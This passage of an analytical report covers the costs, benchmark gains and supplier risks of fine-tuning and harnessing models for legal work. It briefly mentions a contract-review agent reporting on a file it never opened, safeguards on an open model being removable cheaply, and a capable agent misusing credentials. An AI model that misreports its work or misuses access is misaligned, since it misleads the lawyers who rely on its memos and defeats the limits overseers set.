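| Gain without long context and political neutrality | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Gain in the legal average | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Gain on Harvey's LAB | 15.1 | 3.9 |

The recipe helped both models, which supports the claim that it can be reused. But the two models started from similar scores, so these results don't establish how the recipe would affect a stronger base model. The largest gain cannot keep recurring, because GLM-5.2 already passes 84.6% of LAB's criteria and another 15 points would bring it to nearly 100%.

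Results from Kimi models do not show the gain shrinking. Fine-tuning K2.6 raised the all-pass rate by four points, and reinforcement learning on the stronger K3 raised it by nine. However, Harvey trained K3 much more heavily, and neither gain was significant at the 5% level. The effect also depended on the task. Harvey found no significant improvement on the hard questions in PRBench, which test professional reasoning without a long agentic task. The score was 36.0% before training and 36.8% afterwards.

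Specialised products still lead on one current leaderboard. In Artificial Analysis's latest run of LAB, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 scored 20.8% and the general GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%. The gap is about seven tasks, which could be chance. The legal product also has its own search index, so its higher score may not come from its weights.

### How many tasks repay the training

If training costs *F*, and a task costs $c_g$ with the general model and $c_t$ with the trained one, the firm recovers its money after

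$$N = \frac{F}{c_g - c_t}$$

tasks. In Fireworks' test, 100 tasks cost $954 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $84 with the fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a saving of $8.70 per task. A training run costing $450,000, like Thomson's last one, would pay for itself after about 52,000 tasks. A $40 million programme like Thomson Reuters' would need about 4.6 million. This combines one company's running costs with another's training costs for a different model, so it is only an illustration.

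It also gives training credit for a saving that came from changing models. The untrained K2.6 cost $75 per 100 tasks, less than the trained version. What training may have bought was quality, since the number of passes rose from 11 to 15. If each additional memo that needs no correction is worth *V*, training pays off when

$$N(0.04V - 0.09) > F.$$

With 52,000 tasks and a $450,000 run, *V* must be at least about $220. A large US law firm charges more than that for an hour of an associate's time, so the investment could make sense. But only the time spent on corrections counts toward *V*, because a lawyer still has to check every memo.

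Tenet can be judged in the same way. Two months of training on 150 chips would cost about $1.1 million at Thomson Reuters' price of $5 per chip-hour. Fireworks' *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* reports that Tenet costs $0.30 more per task than K3. If each additional passing memo is worth $220, Tenet would recover its training cost after about 57,000 tasks.

Dividing the cost per task by the all-pass rate gives the average cost per passing memo. The testers and tasks differ, so only large gaps in this table are meaningful.

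| System | Tested by | Cost per task | All-pass rate | Cost per passing memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fireworks | $9.54 | 14% | $68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fireworks | $0.75 | 11% | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | Fireworks | $0.84 | 15% | $5.60 |
| Kimi K3 | Vals AI | $5.62 | 10.8% | $52 |
| Tenet | Harvey | $5.92 | 19.7% | $30 |
| Muse Ember | Vals AI, November | $0.12 | 25.0% | $0.48 |

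Hosting can add a large fixed cost. Fireworks' figures assume that the customer pays by the token, but a firm that runs its own weights often rents chips by the hour and pays for them even when they are idle. imec paid $4.54 an hour for an Nvidia H200. A model as large as K2.6 needs about eight, which would cost $26,000 a month if they ran continuously. The firm would have to run about 2,700 tasks a month before this became cheaper than Opus 4.7. It would also have to pay for staff time. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower for open models than for closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling.

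### What falling prices do to the saving

The break-even calculation assumes that the general model's price stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a trained model is *R* times cheaper than a general one and general prices fall by a factor of *g* each year, the advantage lasts

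$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

For the 11-fold advantage in Fireworks' test, this gives about eleven months, unless the firm rebuilds its model on a newer base. The saving also shrinks throughout that time. A firm that runs *n* tasks a year saves in total

$$n\left[\frac{c_g - c_t}{\ln g} - c_t T\right].$$

At Epoch AI's rate, the firm would have to run about 14,400 tasks a month to recover $450,000 before the advantage disappeared. That is 164,000 tasks in all, three times as many as it would need if prices stayed constant.

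Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold decline per year. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold per year.

| Yearly fall in price | How long an 11-fold advantage lasts | Tasks a month to recover $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 months | 6,200 |
| 5-fold | 18 months | 9,100 |
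| 10-fold | 13 months | 13,000 |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 14,400 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Mozilla tracks the list price per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs for a task. The rate of decline also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on a harder one, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also describes the decline as uneven across tasks.

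Applying any of these rates to a firm's contracts assumes that the cost of legal work falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Providers train their models for the abilities that benchmarks measure, so the cost of unusual work may fall more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the firm switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, and that prices keep falling, though DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. The cost of running the trained model may fall too. If it halved every year, the eleven months would become nearly sixteen.

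On LAB, the advantage may have disappeared sooner than Epoch AI's rate implies. In June, the fine-tuned K2.6 passed 15% of tasks at $0.84 per task. By 19 November, Vals AI's leaderboard listed Mistral Large 4 at 15.8% and $0.73, and Muse Ember passed more tasks at a much lower cost. The tests were not identical, but a few repaired criteria could not explain a fifty-fold difference in cost per task, such as the one between Tenet and Muse Ember.

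### Removing outdated parts of the harness

A harness also becomes outdated, though at a lower cost. Parts that compensate for a model's weakness become unnecessary when the weakness disappears, as with the context resets that Anthropic's engineers built for Sonnet 4.5. Such parts may also limit a better model's performance. For example, harnesses usually put every tool result into the context. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tool results, its score on the web-research test BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

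Simple, general tools last longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only a shell and a text editor when it reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and Claude Code still uses both. A plain folder for notes has become more useful with newer models. After 14,000 steps of playing Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 had filled its folder with 31 files, including near-duplicates, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files and three gym badges.

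Data access, permissions and records remain necessary however good the model is. A better model still cannot use documents in a data room it cannot open. Permissions may matter more as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more with a stolen password. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes moving credentials out of the environment where the model's code runs, instead of giving the model a limited credential and assuming it cannot misuse it. Anthropic also stores the full record of each run outside the harness, so engineers can replace the harness without losing the history, and the agent can recover details that a summary left out.

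The contract-review harness contains parts of both kinds.

| Part | Why it is there | What to do when a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| List of contracts with a status for each | The agent skipped files | Remove it and retest |
| Evidence file of quoted clauses | Summaries lost the wording | Remove it and retest on the longest matters |
| Check for a quotation from each contract | The agent reported on a file it had not opened | Count how often it blocks a memo |
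| The firm's rating scale | No general model knows it | Keep it |
| Read-only access and network limits | They limit the harm from a wrong action | Keep them and try to break them |
| Record of each run | People need to trace errors | Keep it |

Developers should run the new model in the full harness, then remove one part at a time and check whether the share of criteria passed changes by more than it varies between unchanged reruns. Two parts can protect against the same failure, in which case the harm appears only when both are removed. Developers therefore also need to test the reduced harness as a whole.

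A test on 40 matters is too small to justify removing every part of the harness that seems to make no difference. If a check prevents a serious error in one memo out of 200, the test will probably contain no such error. A check like that is worth keeping if it costs little to run. An unnecessary page of instructions is a better candidate for removal, because the harness resends it with every call.

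### When to adapt and when to wait

Adapting now makes the most sense for narrow, high-volume work. Harvey's Review Table, for example, extracts data from up to 10,000 documents at a time. Harvey reports that a trained GLM-5.2 beat the strongest alternatives on this work by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an AI research director who recommends considering open models once a company has substantial traffic, data from its users and a reason to care about the cost of each task.

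Private knowledge is another good reason to train a model rather than wait, because better general models will not have it. Harvey and a company called Engram trained a small Qwen model on a fictional law firm's archive of about 100 million tokens. Harvey reports that the model met over 15% more criteria in searches for precedents and used 58% fewer tokens in completed runs. Retrieval can also supply private knowledge, so a firm should compare the two approaches before paying for training.

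Waiting is better when the firm has few tasks or when providers are already trying to fix the model's failure, such as losing track of a long document. It is also better when the firm has no reliable test, since it could not tell whether training had helped. In the meantime, the firm can use a general model in a simple harness, write rubrics and collect the partners' corrections. The harness, rubrics and corrections will still be useful if it trains a model later.

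Waiting is also risky, because the next model may not be good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organization's own work. None met its standard for employees.

A firm can estimate how quickly general models are improving at its own work by running the last three generations on its test. If each generation misses the Pinnacle clause in fewer memos, another release may solve the problem. If all three find the clause but rate the loss of exclusive rights as a minor risk, there is little reason to expect the fourth to match the partners' judgment, and training on their ratings is the better choice.

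## Depending on model providers

Adapting a model ties a firm more closely to the model's supplier, because prompts, checks and adapters work better with that supplier's model than with another's. The supplier may retire the model, raise its price or refuse to sell it, and a government may restrict its use. The firm's losses would then depend on how it adapted the model.

### Who controls what

Besides access to the model, a firm can lose its tuned weights, an affordable price, acceptable contract terms and stable behaviour (the same input still gets an equally good answer next month). The table shows who controls each of these.

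| What the firm can lose | Harness on a closed model | Adapter hosted by the provider | Tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider | The provider | The firm, if it has chips or a host |
| Tuned weights | None exist | The provider, which stores them and can switch them off | The firm, which keeps a copy |
| Price | The provider | The provider | Competing hosts, or the chip market if the firm runs the model itself |
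| Terms | The provider | The provider | The developer, through the licence, which may be stricter for the next release |
| Stable behaviour | The provider, until it retires the version | The provider, until it retires the base model | The firm |

Outsiders can't easily check whether a closed model has changed. Chen and colleagues tried to test every model under the same conditions as Thomson, but they could not rule out that providers sent some requests elsewhere or added their own instructions. A firm that holds the weights can keep them unchanged for as long as it likes, although a hosting company may alter the software that runs them.

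A harness seems the safest investment when the firm owns all the code, but some firms build theirs inside a provider's tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its evaluation tools, the prompts customers had stored with it, and Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, which gave customers about six months to move. A firm that had built everything there had to move its harness and its tests at the same time, which made it harder to check whether the new harness worked as well as the old one.

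### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

OpenAI's customers used to be able to upload examples and train their own version of a closed model, which then ran on OpenAI's servers. In 2026 the company began closing this service in stages. From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones. From 6 January 2027, no self-serve customer will be able to train a new model.

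Existing tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week.

OpenAI told developers by email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and fewer customers need fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). This fits the way general models overtook many specialised ones. But OpenAI had also made fine-tuning less attractive by not offering it for its newest models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer notes that supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement learning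 only for o4-mini. Demand would probably have fallen as those models aged, even if customers still had good reasons to fine-tune. Another customer suspects that OpenAI is ending the service because it needed the chips.

Better instruction-following also cannot teach a model C3 AI's proprietary programming language, or a standard that the partners cannot put into words. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, who thinks developers have split into two groups, with a few companies such as Cursor training models more than ever and nearly everyone else now improving the harness instead. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell products for the second group, but Harvey's and Thomson Reuters' projects fit the description of the first.

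OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it has not always given that much.

| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
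| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |

The two models with three months' notice are the ones many customers had fine-tuned. In its list, OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to negotiate this with its sales team.

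Models in the table seem to stay in service for less and less time. Part of this trend comes from the list itself, since a recent model can appear on it only if OpenAI is retiring it early. Still, a firm that trains an adapter on a closed model should probably not count on much more than a year of use. This may not matter much for an adapter meant only to save money, because at Epoch AI's rate of price decline, an 11-fold cost advantage disappears in eleven months anyway. A retirement date matters more for an adapter that contains the partners' judgement, because no cheaper general model will supply that.

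### What other providers still offer

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud on a different schedule. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep tuning GPT-4o until at least the end of September and run the tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI allows. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised to keep tuned versions running for a year after training ends.

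Microsoft's advice to customers who wanted to switch was to bring their training data and train again. They could move the data but not the tuned weights, so a firm should keep its examples, grading code and settings somewhere that no provider controls. It should also read a provider's conditions closely. To qualify for the GPT-4o extension, a customer had to start tuning on Microsoft's cloud by 31 March 2026, more than a month before OpenAI announced its own withdrawal.

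Google and Amazon had not followed OpenAI by May 2026, when Sawers reported that businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon also sells Nova Forge, which provides checkpoints of its own Nova models and the tools to train them further. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Reddit used Nova Forge to build a moderation model. A firm considering any of these services should ask which model versions it can tune, how long a tuned version will remain available after its base model is retired, and whether it can export the weights.

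### When a supplier changes hands

Many firms use a provider's models through another company's product, so their access also depends on that company's contract with the provider, which they have never seen. Users of the programming tool Cursor learned this on 14 August 2026, when Cursor announced that SpaceX had acquired it and that it would gain access to an enormous fleet of chips for training models (Cursor, 2026). *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) gives the price as $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so Cursor now belonged to one of the competing providers whose models it offered.

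Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. By its account, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, which it said was the longest notice the contract provided. It would supply no new models in the meantime.

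Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell played down the loss, saying OpenAI's models made up only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). A share of traffic can understate how much customers rely on a model if they save expensive models for their hardest work.

The cutoff never took effect. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI agreed to keep its models in it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The deal covers the GPT-6 models, and neither company disclosed the financial terms (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Customers had still spent three months not knowing whether they would have to move.

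Grok Build also keeps the harness that made Cursor popular, as Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Even so, an owner with its own models can favour them without removing competing models. A harness that suits one model can lower another's scores, so the owner's engineers only need to tune the prompts and tools to Grok. Customers would struggle to notice the tuning unless they ran the same tasks in a second harness.

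Other companies that connect customers with many models have also been bought. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models, for $7.5 billion in August. In September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, where most developers find and download open weights. Nvidia already makes the chips that Harvey and Thomson Reuters used for training.

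### When a government objects to a supplier

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

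A defence contractor that built its harness on Claude may therefore need another model for its Pentagon work, even though Anthropic is willing to sell and Claude works as well as before. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every provider of a closed model has that ability, so the court's reasoning could affect other providers too. A developer can't influence a downloaded copy of its model running on the customer's own hardware, which gives cautious buyers another reason to consider open-weight models.

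### How many companies use open weights

Open-weight models now handle a large share of some developers' work. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many providers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 36% in July and less than 10% in December 2025. They accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, because a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much on average. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them.

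These figures overstate the change in business as a whole, because companies that use a gateway have already made switching easy, and companies with large contracts often buy directly from a provider. Kulp found in August that open weights were still far from the norm in large companies. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, described the growth in spending on open models as "marginal but meaningful" and said adoption tended to jump whenever a new Chinese model attracted attention. In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones.

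Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of software tasks that models can complete. It adds that the lag matters mainly for tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours, because both kinds of model can do shorter tasks and neither reliably does longer ones. A firm may therefore lose nothing by choosing an open-weight model for a job like rating a single clause.

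### Two legal models with Chinese bases

The two best-known legal models of 2026 are both built on Chinese base models. Harvey trained Tenet on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters trained Thomson on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Thomson Reuters' launch announcement described the base only as "a strong open-source foundation", according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The company's technology chief, Joel Hron, named Qwen in an interview.

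When a firm runs downloaded weights, all the computing happens on its own machines or its host's, so no client documents are sent to China. The concern is that the model may behave unexpectedly, for example by slanting political answers or writing insecure code in rare circumstances. Kulp quotes a software executive who sees little danger of political bias in technical tasks such as choosing which tool to call. A second executive, at a cybersecurity company, finds that Chinese models tend to perform better but is unsure whether to offer them to customers.

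On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They also say cheap models are part of a Chinese strategy to create lasting dependence, and that replacing one can take months.

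The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- set a standard for where models may come from;
- test Chinese models systematically;
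- build up American open-weight models.

These recommendations have no legal force. In September Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But a law firm may have to act before Congress does, since a client with federal contracts can ask what its lawyers' software is built on, and a firm that uses Tenet or Thomson should be ready to answer.

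The comparison with Huawei also overstates how hard it is for a company that owns its training data and tests to switch base models. Hron told Business Insider that nothing "necessarily ties us to Qwen". Thomson's final training run took three weeks, and C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of base models. The comparison is better for a company that bought an adapted model from someone else and can't retrain it.

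Using Chinese models has also drawn Thomson Reuters into a dispute between its suppliers. The Next Web reports that Thomson Reuters's legal assistant, CoCounsel, still relied mostly on Claude when Thomson launched. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its output on a massive scale. The House Homeland Security Committee makes similar accusations against leading Chinese developers and wants to penalize them. Penalties might affect only the developers, but could also make them less willing or able to supply American customers.

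### The next release

China may restrict supply too. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology that developers have already made public. New open-source releases would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

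Under this draft, Harvey could keep using Kimi K3 but might not get its successor. The controls would not apply to access through a website or API, so a Chinese developer could find it easier to sell its best model as a closed service than to release the weights. American firms would then again depend on a model provider, but a Chinese one.

Developers can also change the terms without government involvement. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and in July 2026 Alibaba said it wanted to charge its biggest users. A licence can also exclude particular uses. Thomson Reuters released a small version of Thomson only for academic and non-commercial purposes, so a competitor cannot build a product on it. The firm's lawyers should read the licence of each release, even if the previous one was permissive.

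A developer may also lose interest in a model series. Cisco trained a security model on Meta's Llama 3.1, and Meta later sidelined the Llama series, though it returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. A model whose base has no successor performs as well as before, but it falls another month behind newer models every month. By Chen and colleagues' optimistic estimate, training can make up for as much as seven months of that gap, and probably less.

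Models that are easy to change are also easier to misuse, which adds to the political pressure on open releases. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Both governments will have more reason to restrict open models as they become stronger.

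### The idea of sovereignty

Chen and colleagues present Thomson as an example of "sovereign AI", which they define as an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern its AI independently. They divide this into five principles and admit that none of them is complete.

| Principle | What retraining an open model provides | What the organisation still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training and the model | Its own weights, which it can train again | Someone else's starting model and its design |
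| Data and tools | Full control over private data and tools | The base model's unknown training data |
| Governance and values | Principles that it chooses and publishes | Imperfect methods for making a model follow them |
| Infrastructure | Free software for training and serving | Chips |
| Economics | Prices at cost, and control over updates | The price and availability of chips |

Chen and colleagues answer the obvious objection, that a company cannot be sovereign over a model Alibaba trained, by arguing that sovereignty is a spectrum. They say that insisting on full ownership would exclude almost everyone, because few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch. This is a reasonable defence of the goal, though it makes "sovereignty" mean much less than it seems to. Thomson Reuters can run and change its current model independently, but it depends on others for a replacement.

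They also argue that a company's dependence on the original open-weight model fades over several generations, because each new generation can start from the company's own previous model. But a company that does this gives up the improvements in newer base models, which can be larger than anything it could achieve by training. Kimi K3 passed many more legal tasks than K2.6 in Artificial Analysis's test, and Harvey got that gain by downloading a new model. C3 AI has likewise repeated its training as stronger open models appeared. In practice, companies seem to prefer a better base model to more independence.

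Chen and colleagues see a further, small risk that developers will restrict which parts of a released model others can change. Researchers have begun to look for ways to build in properties that later training cannot remove, mainly so that users cannot strip out safety features. If this works, developers could lock in harmless properties too. Chen and colleagues see little reason for them to do so, but a government could require it.

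Hron compares using closed models to renting a house, which gives you a roof but no equity. The comparison leaves out how quickly a model loses value. The experts' rubrics, the cleaned archive, the training code and a team that knows how to use them keep their value, and most of the $40 million went to them. A firm can have all of these while using a closed model.

### Most adapters use several models

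The companies that train their own models all still buy from others. Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5–10% of the inference in CoCounsel, mostly reviewing large sets of documents. Claude and models from OpenAI and Google handle much of the rest. C3 AI uses Narwhal for its own programming language and documentation, while its wider platform accepts any model. Cursor has offered its Composer models alongside models from outside providers.

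This division of labour makes economic sense because a specialised model pays off soonest on narrow, high-volume work. It also limits the damage if any one supplier disappears. Thomson Reuters could shift document review to Claude, at a higher price, or move some of Claude's work to Thomson. But the company still depends on closed models for at least some of the other 90–95%, so owning Thomson only strengthens its bargaining position and provides a fallback for part of its work.

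A second model provides protection only if the same event cannot remove both. Kimi and Qwen come from different companies, but the same Chinese export rules and American procurement ban would apply to both. Two closed models bought through one cloud company depend on the same contract. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is an American open-weight alternative. It passed fewer tasks than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in Dan and colleagues' programming tests, but an emergency fallback only has to be good enough for the work.

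### How portable a harness is

Some parts of a harness work with any model, including the connection to the firm's document store, the permissions, the record of each run and the check that a quotation appears in a contract. The test matters and rubrics also work with any model. Prompts usually transfer in part. For example, prompts that GEPA wrote for a small Qwen model also improved GPT-4.1 Mini's results.

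Other parts fit one model closely: the format of tool calls, the point at which the harness summarises the history, the setting for how long the model reasons, and reminders that correct one model's tendencies. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, expects the use of open-weight models to keep growing, partly because developers have yet to adapt many harnesses and programming tools to work with whichever model the user chooses. However, a harness that supports every model by avoiding each provider's special features may get worse results from the model the firm uses. The firm can keep those features as long as it knows which ones they are and has a substitute for each.

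Adapters don't transfer from one base model to another. A trained model may also depend on its harness, so changing the model and harness together can reduce performance more than the two changes would separately.

### Rehearsing a switch

A firm can find out how dependent it is on a model provider by practising a switch before it has to make one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare output, speed and cost before switching.

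1. List every place where the harness names a model or uses a feature that only one provider offers. Keep copies of all prompts, rubrics, training examples and run records outside the provider's systems.
2. Send all model calls through one piece of the firm's own code, so that changing the model means changing a setting.
3. Choose a fallback that differs from the main model in provider, cloud company and, if possible, country. Finish the contract and the security review in advance, since these can take longer than the technical work.
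4. Run the held-out matters on both models, at least twice each, in the harness as it stands. Compare the share of criteria passed as well as the all-pass rate.
5. Give the developers a fixed time, such as two weeks, to repair what broke. Record the remaining gap in quality and the difference in cost.
6. If the firm uses an adapter, train it once on the fallback's base, or on another open-weight model if the fallback is closed. Repeat the safety and forgetting tests.
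7. Send a small share of real work to the fallback all year, so that faults appear before an emergency.
8. Have software check the provider's retirement dates, which OpenAI publishes in a form that programs can read, and repeat the rehearsal when either model changes.

The total time a rehearsal takes matters as much as its final score. Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 had 92, and OpenAI can retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Harvey spent two months training Tenet. A firm that needed that long to retrain would have had about two weeks of Cursor's notice period left for testing, approval and repairs. If a rehearsal takes longer than the notice in a firm's contract, the firm should negotiate for more notice or simplify its adaptation.

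A firm can probably stop after the fourth of the eight steps if it uses a general model in a simple harness and its lawyers could do the work themselves for a month. A company whose customers rely on its product every day also needs the later steps.

### Whether adaptation spreads power

Chen and colleagues are concerned that a few rich companies control the leading models and that everyone else depends on them. They argue that retraining open weights lets many more institutions own a competitive model. The evidence supports part of this. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies can afford a final training run that costs less than $450,000, and firms as different as Reddit, Cisco and Thomson Reuters have trained models for their own purposes. Even firms that never train a model benefit, because a credible alternative limits what closed providers can charge. Open models' share on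 Vercel's gateway rose 20 points in a single month, which suggests that at least some customers can switch quickly.

The opposing view is that adaptation only moves the dependence elsewhere. Thomson, Tenet and Cursor's Composer 2 all started from models made by two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Hundreds of adapted products could share a base model, along with its hidden faults and uncertain supply. Developers can't fully inspect the base model either. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed how to reproduce its training data. Deep retraining is also too expensive for most law firms, as Thomson's whole programme cost $40 million. These firms would have to buy a retrained model from a company like Thomson Reuters or Harvey, which would add another supplier.

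Open weights spread control over the models that exist today, because once a firm has downloaded a model, no developer can switch it off, change it or raise its price. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers never had that protection. But control over the next generation stays with the few companies that can train a strong base model, and adapting a current model gives a firm no say in what they release. Another strong source of open weights would reduce this dependence more than cheaper training methods would. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States did not yet have such a source that could match the Chinese models on both price and performance.
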